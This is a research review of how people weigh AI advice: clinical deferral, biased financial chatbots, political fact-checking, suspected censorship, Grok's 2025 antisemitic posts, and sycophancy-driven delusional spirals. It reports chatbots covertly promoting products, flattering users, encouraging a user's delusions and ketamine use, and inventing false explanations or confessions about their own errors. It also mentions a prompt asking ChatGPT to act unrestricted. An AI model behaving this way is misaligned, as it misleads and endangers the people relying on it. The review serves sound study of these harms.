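An AI's agreement can also be weaker evidence than it seems, because the AI may be partly repeating the user's opinion rather than giving an independent one. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial of two ways for clinicians to work with an AI, some clinicians gave their diagnoses before the AI produced its own. In a sample of only 58 cases, the AI's output then included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it answered independently.

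The public also judges health advice by what it expects to hear. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed 1,502 US adults written conversations in which someone asked a human nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT for advice about cholesterol and about chest discomfort. Some read intuitive advice, such as going to the emergency room with chest discomfort, while others read accurate but surprising advice, such as treating the discomfort as acid reflux because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely.

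Participants rated the credibility of the nurse's advice at 3.53 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.13 for the AI nurse's and 3.21 for ChatGPT's. Intuitive advice averaged 3.46 and surprising advice 3.12, so intuitiveness mattered about as much as the source. Intuitiveness mattered more than the source when participants rated, on a four-point scale, whether the patient should follow the advice. Intuitive advice scored 0.28 points higher than surprising advice, while the nurse's advice scored about 0.15 points higher than the AIs'.

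Participants found intuitive health advice more credible than surprising advice, which Landrum called a clear example of confirmation bias in *People trust human nurses more than AI* (Dolan, 2026). It could also be the ordinary Bayesian response to a surprising claim. The gap was larger for chest discomfort (0.48 points) than for cholesterol (0.20), which may reflect caution, because someone who wrongly stays home with a heart attack could die. All of the advice was accurate, so the experiment measured reluctance to believe correct advice. It did not test whether people accept wrong advice that sounds right, though the same habit would make them more likely to.

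People can still be swayed by wrong advice after committing to their own answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, then showed them an LLM's answers and the sources it cited. The researchers did not plant the LLM's errors. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% because they corrected 110 wrong answers, but they also abandoned 23 right ones.

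In 48 cases, the physician was initially right and the LLM was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the cited sources supported the LLM's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The physicians who gave up a right answer had looked at the evidence, so inattention alone can't explain their errors.

The citations may not have caused all of that difference. A physician who already found the LLM's answer plausible may have been more inclined to think its sources supported it, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomly vary whether the sources supported the answer.

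### When suspicion does not help

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested whether people resist advice from someone who stands to profit from it. Their experiment at the University of Bayreuth used a choice between two imaginary funds that tracked the same index. Fund A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value, while fund B took 6 units and 3%.

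The better fund depended on how much a person had already decided to invest. Before any growth, someone paying in 100 units at a time would keep 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 units of each payment with fund A and 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 with fund B, so fund B was better. At 45 units, fund A was better because the investor would keep 39.1 units rather than 37.8. Investors could therefore have caught bad advice with a little arithmetic.

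Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better fund. Others had to exchange at least one message with a human or chatbot adviser, and the fund that adviser promoted was chosen at random. The chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, was instructed to promote one fund, and investors didn't know about these instructions. The human advisers earned a commission if the investor chose the fund they promoted.

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
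|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90% | 35% |
| Lay person | 80% | 49% |
| Financial professional | 82% | 38% |

When the neutral chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share of good choices fell by 29 percentage points. Presenting it as the bank's chatbot made no significant difference, although those investors knew that another participant, representing the bank, would earn a bonus that depended on their choice. Given the uncertainty in the estimate, this disclosure could have prevented up to about 9 points of the drop, but most of the drop would remain.

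The disclosure gave investors a reason to be suspicious, but they did not know which fund paid the bank. The sensible response was to ignore the advice and work out which fund was better. Few had much reason to bother, because under the experiment's payment rule the better fund was worth on average only about 6 pence more to someone who invested the maximum. People choosing a real pension might respond differently to the same warning.

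Greubel and colleagues conclude that even investors who choose well on their own are susceptible to biased advice. Among people who invested enough to make fund B the better choice, 88% chose it without advice, but only 48% did when a chatbot promoted fund A. However, when fund A was the better choice, only 28% of unadvised investors chose it. Most unadvised investors picked fund B whichever fund was better, perhaps because they looked for the lower management fee. Many of those who were right to pick fund B therefore probably didn't know why it was better, which would make them easy to dissuade.

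### When deferring makes sense

Whether it pays to defer depends on how often each side is right. Suppose a doctor is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and an AI on 95%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the AI is right is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.3}{0.95 \times 0.3 + 0.05 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.285}{0.32} \approx 0.89$$

A doctor who always defers to the AI will abandon a right answer in 11% of their disagreements and correct a wrong one in the other 89%. If the doctor cannot tell these cases apart, deferring is the best policy.

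In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians disagreed with an AI's diagnosis in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted the AI's diagnosis in 79% of those cases and were right 95.9% of the time. When they rejected it, they were right only 31.7% of the time. Clinicians who stood by their own judgement made most of the avoidable mistakes in this study. After seeing the AI's advice, clinicians corrected 384 errors and introduced 46 new ones, only 13 of which were in cases where they had first disagreed with the AI.

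An accurate AI also gives people few errors to accept. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which accuracy fell after AI assistance in 0.6% of observations. Only 0.2% met the paper's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. In the trials with planted errors, 30% to 52% of the advice was wrong in the cases where errors could appear, so those trials show how people respond to an error but not how often they would encounter one.

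Even a user who could catch an error may be right not to look for it. Checking is worthwhile when

$$\text{error rate} \times \text{share of errors caught} \times \text{cost of an error} > \text{cost of checking}$$

Suppose a check takes ten minutes and catches half of all errors, and each uncaught error wastes five hours. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, a check saves three minutes on average, which is less time than it takes. At 10%, it saves 15 minutes, so it is worth doing. If an error could kill a patient, a check may be worthwhile even at a very low error rate.

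Users estimate how often the AI errs from their prior beliefs about it, and how many of its errors they will catch from their prior beliefs about their own competence. Either estimate can be wrong. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found that experts and more self-confident users were less likely to follow incorrect advice, and that people with negative attitudes to AI agreed with it less. But none of the reviewed studies tested whether prior attitudes affected performance.

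Deferring to an AI is harder to justify when people have already seen the evidence against it, like the physicians who had watched whether 60 patients recovered, because checking then takes almost no effort. People also make a mistake when they keep using the AI's average error rate after finding a specific reason for doubt. An AI that is right 95% of the time overall may be much less reliable on a case that a specialist recognises as unusual.

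## Do political beliefs decide which AI errors people accept?

Most of the AI errors described so far concerned subjects that aren't partisan, such as diagnoses, forecasts and diagrams. On a subject like gun control, people may want one answer to be true and may suspect the AI of favouring the other party. In recent experiments, both the preference and the suspicion affected how far people moved towards an AI's answer. On average, people still moved towards it, even when it was wrong or the AI seemed to favour the other party.

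### Wrong verdicts on headlines

An early experiment on fact-checking by LLMs used a model that was poor at it. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw ChatGPT 3.5's assessment of each headline. The model labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and gave an uncertain verdict on the other two. But it labelled only 3 of the 20 true headlines true, labelled 4 false, and gave an uncertain verdict on the other 13.

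DeVerna and colleagues found little sign that the effects of fact-checks on belief in headlines depended on whether a headline suited the participant's party. Among people who saw ChatGPT's assessments, belief in the four true headlines it called false was 12.75 percentage points lower than among people who saw none, and belief in the two false headlines it rated "unsure" was 9.12 points higher. Participants may have taken "unsure" as a good sign, which would have been reasonable, since 13 of the 15 headlines with that rating were true. Overall, ChatGPT's assessments did not help people tell true headlines from false ones, while fact-checks written by humans widened the gap in belief between the two by 18 points.

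Newer chatbots do better, though some do better than others. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box US elections* (2026) tested six models on questions a voter might ask. GPT-5.5 gave accurate, specific and complete answers 89% of the time, and Muse Spark did so 61% of the time. Across all models, 12% of answers could have seriously misled voters. Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

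He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built two fact-checking chatbots that could search the web and had opposite political slants. One drew on left-leaning outlets such as The Guardian and MSNBC, and the other on right-leaning outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. Both also had instructions to reflect their side's principles and to cite fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible. Participants saw a list of example outlets but not the instructions, and most recognised which way each chatbot leaned.

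Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5, discussed each headline with a chatbot, and rated it again. In the first experiment, 412 Americans used two chatbots, each for four headlines. In the second, 293 Americans chose one chatbot and used it for all eight. The table shows the average change in trust.

| Headline and verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
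|---|---|---|
| True, and the chatbot called it true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, but the chatbot called it false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, and the chatbot called it false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, but the chatbot called it true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

When a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, people's trust in the headline fell about as much as it rose when the chatbot correctly called it true. Wrongly calling a false headline true had a smaller effect. The sizes of these effects are hard to compare because He and colleagues did not plant the errors, and a headline that misleads a chatbot may also look odd to people. Nobody rated a headline twice without consulting a chatbot in between, so some of the change in trust may also come from participants sensing that the researchers expected it.

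Political distance mattered mainly in the first experiment, where trust in true headlines rose less when both the headline and the chatbot were far from the participant's own politics. For example, when a conservative read good news for Democrats, a chatbot that seemed liberal raised their trust in it less than one that seemed moderate. By the paper's estimates, when a headline was four points from the participant on a seven-point political scale, each extra point between the participant and the chatbot reduced the rise in trust by about 0.1. The chatbot's perceived politics had no detectable effect on how far trust in false headlines fell. In the second experiment, the headline's own politics also affected trust in false headlines, but the paper's text and its coefficient give opposite directions for the effect.

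This analysis pools correct and incorrect verdicts, and the chatbots were correct about 80% to 91% of the time. It therefore can't show whether people accept an error more readily from a chatbot on their own political side.

### Claims that suit one's own side

People can also reject a correct AI answer because it conflicts with their politics. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026) had participants read a claim made up to suit supporters of gun control, which said that a fall in gun ownership had given Kentucky its lowest rate of violent crime in 50 years. An AI fact-checker then told them that gun ownership had not changed, so it could not explain the drop in crime.

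Each participant's "stance" score, from 1 to 7, was the average of their views on gun laws and their general political ideology. A higher score meant more liberal and more in favour of gun control. After the correction, participants rated their belief in the false claim from −3 (firmly disbelieve) to 3 (firmly believe).

The 302 people in the first study expected the fact-checker to be right about 70% of the time, but individual guesses ranged from 0% to 100%. After the correction, participants who scored one point higher on the stance scale rated their belief in the false claim 0.29 points higher on average. General trust in AI did not predict whether participants still believed the claim.

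In the second study, the researchers randomly told each of 1,072 people that the fact-checker was either 67% or 97% accurate. Participants also rated its reliability from 1 to 7.

| Difference for each extra point of stance | "67% accurate" | "97% accurate" |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the false claim | +0.43 | +0.28 |
| Rated reliability of the fact-checker | −0.18 | −0.08 |

Someone with a stance of 6 would believe the claim about 1.7 points more than someone with a stance of 2 with the less accurate fact-checker, and about 1.1 points more with the more accurate one. Higher accuracy therefore weakened the link between politics and belief by about a third.

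Politics also affected what people thought of the fact-checker. In the first study, participants who were more liberal expected it to be slightly more accurate before they saw its answer. In the second, after it contradicted a claim that suited liberals, they rated it less reliable than conservatives did. But general trust in AI predicted these reliability ratings much better than politics did, with each extra point of trust corresponding to a rating 0.57 points higher.

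Someone without any political motive could respond in a similar way, as Amaddio and colleagues acknowledge, because under Bayes' rule a more accurate source is stronger evidence. Suppose one person gives the claim a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2. If a fact-checker that is 67% accurate denies the claim, they should move to 0.66 and 0.11. If the fact-checker is 97% accurate, they should move to 0.11 and 0.01, so the gap between them should narrow far more than it did in the experiment. Motivated reasoning could explain why the gap stayed so wide, but participants also may not have believed the 97% figure. On average, they rated the "97% accurate" fact-checker only 4.99 out of 7 for reliability, compared with 4.53 for the other.

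Amaddio and colleagues also did not ask participants how strongly they believed the claim before the correction. Supporters of gun control probably believed it more from the start, so they could have changed their minds as much as anyone and still ended up believing it more. The correction may have reduced the divide. In the team's earlier research, views on gun control had a correlation of 0.44 with belief in the claim among about 1,500 people who saw no correction. In the second study, the correlation was 0.34 when the less accurate fact-checker made the correction and 0.23 when the more accurate one did. These figures come from separate groups, so the comparison is rough.

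An AI's verdict can also be too vague to help people. In Manghi's experiment in Rome, politically convenient errors became more common after participants saw an AI's estimates, but overall accuracy did not drop significantly. Participants judged 84% of news items correctly before seeing the estimates and 80% afterwards. They made more errors when the AI's estimate was close to 50%, whether or not the error suited their politics, though those items may just have been harder to judge. The AI was Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, but Manghi did not tell participants this, so their opinions of Grok or Musk cannot explain the result.

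### Chatbots that seem to favour the other side

Many Americans think AI leans left. *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay about a study of models released by late summer 2025, reports that even Democrats saw a left-wing slant in almost all of them. It also reports that participants rated Grok the most left-wing, although Musk has complained publicly about "woke" AI. But *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) later found that liberals approved of models' default answers more than conservatives did, with Grok as the only exception. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that Grok 4.3 leaned significantly more conservative than Grok 3. Someone who judged Grok's politics by an older version could therefore be wrong about the current one.

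People can also judge an AI company differently from its chatbot's answers. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and that the gap has since grown to 12 points.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested what happens when people learn that a chatbot may be biased against their party. Their 2,144 American participants each agreed with at least one of six popular economic claims that mainstream academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves affordable housing. Each participant discussed one of these claims for three rounds with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as possible without making up evidence.

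The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups before the conversation. One group saw no warning. Another read that AI systems may be biased despite their developers' efforts. A third read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The last group read the same warning along with facts about the politics of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Republicans read that Altman had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had donated to Democrats, and saw a photograph of Altman with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read about Altman's $1 million donation to Trump's inaugural fund and saw a photograph of Altman with Trump.

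Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken claim fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the warning about training data and by 0.86 after the warning that included Altman. The Altman warning therefore made ChatGPT 28% less persuasive (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%), and it reduced the share of people who completely abandoned the claim from 34.4% to 22.1%. The general warning about bias had no detectable effect.

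The warnings also slightly reduced people's trust in AI chatbots in general, so a claim about one company's politics can lower trust in other companies' systems.

### What the arguing shows

DiGiuseppe and Robison used the transcripts to study why the warnings worked. People who took bias as a quick reason to ignore ChatGPT would probably put less effort into the conversation. People who felt their side was under attack would probably resist, either by dismissing the evidence or by thinking up arguments against it. The researchers counted the words each participant wrote and had an LLM compare the transcripts in pairs to judge which participant was more argumentative and which was more dismissive.

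Participants who had seen the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, but were not noticeably more dismissive. This counts against the idea that they had stopped paying attention. DiGiuseppe and Robison consider the pattern closest to what motivated reasoning would produce.

However, someone who only wants the truth also has good reason to argue with a biased source. A shopper who learns that a salesperson earns a commission may ask more questions because the answers now need more checking. The transcripts show that people resisted more, but not what they hoped to achieve.

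If people were defending their party, the warning would probably also have a larger effect on strong partisans, or on people who especially dislike the other party. The researchers found no significant difference for either group. Splitting the sample makes such differences harder to detect, so this is only mild evidence against a partisan motive.

The warning's effect also persisted when the researchers accounted for whether the mistaken claim matched the participant's party line, which is hard to reconcile with either explanation. For example, a Republican who supports rent control has no Republican position to defend when a supposedly left-wing chatbot argues against it. This person also has a reason to find the argument more credible than usual, because it goes against the chatbot's supposed politics. If such people still resisted, they may have just disliked being corrected by a chatbot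 they associated with the other party, whatever the subject.

No participants read that ChatGPT was biased towards their own party. Adding a group who did could help to separate these explanations. That group should be warier of the chatbot if people are wary of any slanted source, but not if they resist only their opponents.

### Do conservatives and progressives respond differently?

University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* describes two experiments with 370 social media users in the United States and Britain. Participants saw true and false news posts with an AI fact-check, a human fact-check, or no fact-check. The AI fact-checks reduced belief in false news more than the human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both and gave more weight to the reputation of the news source.

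Jason Thatcher, one of the researchers, suggests that progressives may trust technology more, while conservatives find humans more familiar and predictable. These attitudes may have changed since the experiments, which used news from 2020 and 2022. In late 2023, the first of Amaddio and colleagues' studies still found that liberals expected more accuracy from an AI fact-checker. But Republicans now think better of OpenAI than Democrats do.

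In a separate experiment, Hegemann (2025) had 1,450 Republicans use a simulated social media site. *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement...* reports that AI fact-checks could do more than traditional ones to stop Republicans sharing false posts by other Republicans. The two results do not contradict each other, because whether people share a post does not always depend on whether they believe it. But they make it hard to argue that conservatives generally ignore AI fact-checkers.

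### Political beliefs change the size of the response

The three main experiments tested different political beliefs in different ways.

| Experiment | Political belief | How it varied | Was the AI right? | Main political effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amaddio and colleagues | Stance on gun control | Researchers measured it | Yes | Supporters of gun control believed the false claim more, especially with a "67% accurate" fact-checker |
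| He and colleagues | Distance from the chatbot and the headline | Researchers set the chatbots' slant but measured how people saw it | Usually | Trust in distant true headlines rose less with a distant chatbot |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | ChatGPT's bias against one's party | Researchers assigned the warnings | Yes, by the economists' standard | ChatGPT was 28% less persuasive |

Two experiments, one by He and colleagues and one by DiGiuseppe and Robison, measured beliefs before and after the conversation. In both, people on average moved towards the AI's answer even when they had reason to think it was on the other side. Participants in Amaddio and colleagues' study ended up disbelieving the false claim on average, which fits this pattern, but the study didn't measure their beliefs beforehand, so we can't tell how far they moved. A minority may also have moved away from the answer without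 this showing in the averages.

A small difference in belief can change what someone does. Suppose a voter will support a policy only if they think the probability that an economic claim is true is above 0.5, and they start at 0.65. A chatbot that lowers this by 0.20, to 0.45, changes their vote. If a warning makes the chatbot 28% less persuasive, the probability falls by only about 0.14, to 0.51, and they still support the policy.

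The harm from this resistance depends on whether the AI is right. In the experiments on gun control and economics, the AI was arguing against a mistake, so distrust led to under-reliance. The same distrust might protect people from an AI that was wrong, but neither experiment tested this. He and colleagues observed responses to wrong answers but did not separate them by political distance. There is therefore better evidence that politics makes people resist correct answers than that it makes them accept wrong ones.

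All three experiments used American participants, whose party loyalties may be stronger or more closely tied to particular issues than those of people elsewhere. Manghi's Italian sample is too small to settle this. Where researchers measured a belief instead of assigning it, another difference between participants could account for its apparent effect. For example, supporters of gun control may read different news than opponents and therefore know different things about guns and crime.

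Each experiment also lasted only one session. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants read one short warning before one conversation, and many of those who saw no warning had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics. People who hear for years that a chatbot is biased toward the other party may become more resistant to it, or they may come to ignore the accusation once they find the chatbot useful.

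### Choosing a chatbot

In everyday life, people who distrust a chatbot's politics can ask a different one. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, analysed about 1.67 million fact-checking requests that X users made to two AI chatbots, Grok and Perplexity, between February and September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the opposite was true of Perplexity.

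He and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their second experiment, where participants could choose a chatbot after seeing examples of its news outlets. Among liberals, 89% chose the left-leaning chatbot, as did 75% of moderates, while 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

People's choice of chatbot affects which errors they encounter. When Grok and Perplexity rated the same post on X, one called it true and the other false 13.6% of the time. If those posts were simply true or false, at least one chatbot was wrong each time. A Republican and a Democrat who use different chatbots could therefore come away with opposite beliefs, even if they are equally willing to trust a chatbot's answers.

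Neither party's preferred chatbot was clearly more accurate. Renault and colleagues compared the chatbots with human fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64% of the time.

Renault and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans, in which fact-checks from both Grok and Perplexity made people's beliefs more accurate. Republicans and Democrats responded differently to fact-checks they knew came from Grok, but not to those they knew came from Perplexity, perhaps because fewer people associate Perplexity with a party.

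A user's politics can change the answer a chatbot gives. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* tested chatbots with scripted users who asked the same questions and differed only in their stated politics. It found that Grok accommodated conservative users but gave centrist answers to liberals. Grok also accommodated climate sceptics more than the other chatbots did, so a sceptic who mentions their views first should not count its agreement as independent support.

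## When do people take an AI error for a hidden truth?

Someone who thinks AI companies have made every chatbot deny a particular claim may ignore all the denials and treat a single "yes" as the truth slipping out, where others would see an error. A voter who thinks one chatbot favours the other party can ask a different one, but that doesn't help someone who distrusts them all on this claim. Which reading of the "yes" makes sense depends on the person's prior about the AI, particularly about why it gives the answers it does.

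### The censored chatbot

Suppose a user believes that a company has trained its chatbot to deny a claim, but that the training sometimes fails. The user thinks the chatbot would deny the claim, say, 95% of the time if it were true and 99% of the time if it were false. By these estimates, the chatbot is five times as likely to slip and affirm the claim if it is true (5%) as if it is false (1%), so a single slip is evidence for the claim.

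A denial hardly counts against the claim, because the user expected a denial either way. It multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. After ten denials and one slip, the evidence still favours the claim:

$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.99}\right)^{10} \times \frac{0.05}{0.01} \approx 0.66 \times 5 \approx 3.3$$

A user who initially gave the claim a probability of 0.5 would now give it 0.77, although the chatbot denied it in ten of its eleven answers. It would take about 39 denials to offset the effect of one slip on the user's belief.

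If someone thinks the chatbot is uncensored and would deny a true claim only 10% of the time, one denial should lower their belief in the claim from 0.5 to 0.09, while the suspicious user's belief drops only to 0.49. If slips are random errors that happen 1% of the time whether or not the claim is true, a slip is not evidence for or against the claim.

The user's prior belief in the claim matters too. A suspicious user who gave the claim a probability of 0.01 would raise it only to 0.05 after one slip. Anyone who is convinced by a single slip probably already found the claim plausible or wanted it to be true.

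The suspicious user also assumes that the chatbot knows the truth, but a company can censor a chatbot's answers whether or not they are true. *Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger et al., 2026) points out that people have written about John F. Kennedy's assassination for decades, and that LLMs learn the speculation along with the official account. Suppose an unfiltered chatbot would repeat a popular conspiracy theory 20% of the time, whether or not the theory is true, and a filter removes 95% of those answers. The chatbot will then repeat the theory 1% of the time in either case. In this example, the user is right that the company filters the answers, but the ones that get through are only evidence of what people have written.

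### Companies do restrict what chatbots say

FitzGerald and colleagues tested seven chatbots in late 2024 with questions about nine conspiracy theories, written as if by someone casually curious. Google's Gemini gave stock replies to 36 of the questions, for example that it couldn't help with elections and politics for now. Across the chatbots, racist theories drew the most open disapproval, while answers about Kennedy often left several possibilities open. The researchers had to infer the companies' rules from these answers because the companies hadn't published clear policies.

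The unevenness that users notice is real. But a cautious company may block a whole topic, including true statements about it, so a refusal is poor evidence of whether any particular claim is true.

Suspicion of a company can also be justified. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* reports that Grok 4's reasoning traces, the text it produces while working towards an answer, showed it searching for Musk's posts on subjects such as immigration and abortion. xAI said it would correct this. The traces showed how the system worked, but they were not evidence that Musk was right about immigration.

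### What should change a person's mind

A suspicious user can test the theory by counting all the answers. Over 200 answers, the user in the example should expect about ten slips if the claim is true and two if it is false. If there are only two, the evidence is about 140 to 1 against the claim, even on the assumption that the company censors the chatbot:

$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.99}\right)^{198} \times 5^2 \approx 0.007$$

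This calculation requires the answers to be independent, so the user would have to start a new conversation for each one. Few users will do that, and most people don't know how often to expect an error anyway.

A slip seen in a screenshot is weaker evidence than one seen in your own chat, because people rarely share the denials. If users ask the chatbot about the claim 1,000 times, at least one slip is almost certain whether or not the claim is true. A viral screenshot is therefore almost no evidence for the claim, even if the chatbot really is censored.

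It also helps to ask about a cover-up that the user has just invented. If the chatbot affirms it as often as the suspected one, its slips are probably errors. If it affirms a claim only after the user hints at believing it, it is probably just agreeing. The hidden-truth view would gain support if slips kept appearing however people worded the question, and especially if they contained non-public details that someone could then confirm.

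### Grok's posts of July 2025

On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". It also made insinuations about a user's surname, Steinberg, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). The Forward's *Grok's Nazi break with reality is fueling real-life delusions* reports that when a user asked what was going on, Grok replied that "Elon's tweaks dialed back the PC filters".

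Some people concluded that the filters had been hiding the truth. Andrew Torba, the founder of the far-right social network Gab, wrote that Silicon Valley was spending billions to prevent what Grok had just done, and that the screenshots had gone viral "because they were true". Another user called the episode "a crack in the matrix". The Forward adds that people assumed robots are logical and good at finding patterns, and concluded that any pattern Grok reported had to be real. Some took the deletion of the posts as further proof.

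Grok's reply about the filters had some basis in fact. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had changed Grok's instructions a few days earlier, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. xAI later blamed an update containing outdated code, which it said had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones (quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*). Either change could have produced the posts whether or not they were true.

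People found errors in the posts they could check. Users pointed out that Grok had misidentified the person it called "Cindy Steinberg". CBS News reports that Grok acknowledged the mistake several times but kept making claims about Steinberg. The deletions are also weak evidence that the posts were true, because xAI had reason to remove praise of Hitler whether or not it believed the claims. In a statement carried by DW, xAI said it had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X".

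Torba was already an open antisemite, so he would have found Grok's posts credible even without a theory about censorship. He may also have wanted them to be true. His comments fit all of these explanations.

His reaction was also atypical. Blue Square Alliance, which campaigns against antisemitism, analysed posts on X about the episode and found mainly disgust and fear.

People had protested against edits to a chatbot before. In 2016, Twitter users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages. When Microsoft edited the tweets, people used the tag #JusticeForTay to demand that it stop, according to *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (2025). Some protesters may have believed the tweets, but a person can object to the editing or enjoy the joke without believing them.

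### People who thought ChatGPT had revealed something

Several people told The New York Times in 2025 that ChatGPT had revealed hidden knowledge to them. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) summarises the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who had started using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He followed the chatbot's advice to take more ketamine and cut ties with his family.

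Grok's posts are fairly easy to separate from people's explanations of them, but in Torres's case the chatbot's responses and his explanation developed together. According to The Forward, ChatGPT encouraged the idea that reality was "glitching" when something felt wrong in his life. Because the chatbot was agreeing with him, he did not need a theory of censorship to explain away a series of denials.

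*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm. An LLM labelled the messages, and its labels matched the researchers' majority view 78% of the time on a sample they labelled themselves. Chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. Two of the 19 users felt they had to share their discoveries with authorities such as the media or scientific institutions.

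Most of these chats were with GPT-4o, an older model. *DelusionEval* (2026) gave newer chatbots the earlier parts of real conversations from 18 users who reported delusional spirals, and recorded how the chatbots continued them. They still showed behaviours linked to such spirals.

### How agreement builds certainty

Chatbots trained on users' ratings tend to tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Chandra and colleagues built a mathematical model to test whether sycophancy could mislead even someone who reasons perfectly.

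In the model, a user and a chatbot discuss a false claim for 100 rounds. The user starts by giving the claim a probability of 0.5 and states an opinion in each round. The chatbot then looks at two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the user's stated opinion, and makes it up if necessary.

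A user who thinks the chatbot is impartial will treat each reported fact as 3-to-2 evidence. Once the user has heard twelve more facts for the false claim than against it, the odds are about 130 to 1 in its favour:

$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{12} \approx 130$$

When the chatbot was sycophantic in every round, half of the simulated users became more than 99% certain of the false claim. With an impartial chatbot, almost none did.

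When the chatbot could report only true facts, fewer users came to believe something false, but some still did. With two facts to choose from, at least one points the wrong way 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), so the chatbot can usually support a false belief without lying.

Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped only partly. When between 10% and 50% of its replies were sycophantic, warned users still became certain of the false claim more often than users of an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, they could detect the sycophancy and discount it. Chandra and colleagues suggest that sycophancy is harder to detect when the chatbot selects true facts than when it invents them. Torres, too, eventually suspected that the chatbot was flattering him, but his delusion continued.

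The model shows that people can become certain of something false without reasoning badly. It doesn't show how often this happens, and real users can also hear from friends, read the news or close the chat.

Chatbots don't always agree with the user. In FitzGerald and colleagues' audit, chatbots countered the conspiracy theory they were asked about in 78% of answers to leading questions and 73% of answers to neutral ones. But the researchers asked single questions, while the people in Moore and colleagues' study often talked to chatbots for months.

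### Invented explanations and remembered opinions

Someone who suspects a cover-up may ask the chatbot about it. *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (Erdal, 2025) identified 24 real conversations in which users confronted a chatbot about an obvious error over several messages, and analysed six in detail. In one, a user was trying to get around the restrictions on an iPad, and none of ChatGPT's download links worked. When the user asked whether it had made up websites, ChatGPT replied "You got me there!" and apologised for misleading the user.

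The user now had a confession of deliberate deception, but a language model has no record of its motives to consult. The user had also first told ChatGPT to play an unrestricted version of itself and make up any answers it didn't know, so the confession may have been part of the role.

Another user complained about a series of broken links to a laptop manufacturer's website. ChatGPT suggested that the link had changed "since I last checked", although it had never checked. A third user asked whether a wrong asteroid number was a hallucination, and ChatGPT said it wasn't.

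Erdal calls this "performative accountability", meaning that the chatbot produces the kind of explanation the user's question calls for. If it would admit to a cover-up whether or not there was one, its admission is not evidence of one. Grok's remark about filters deserves the same caution, even though xAI had changed the instructions. Erdal's examples involve GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and newer models may explain their errors differently.

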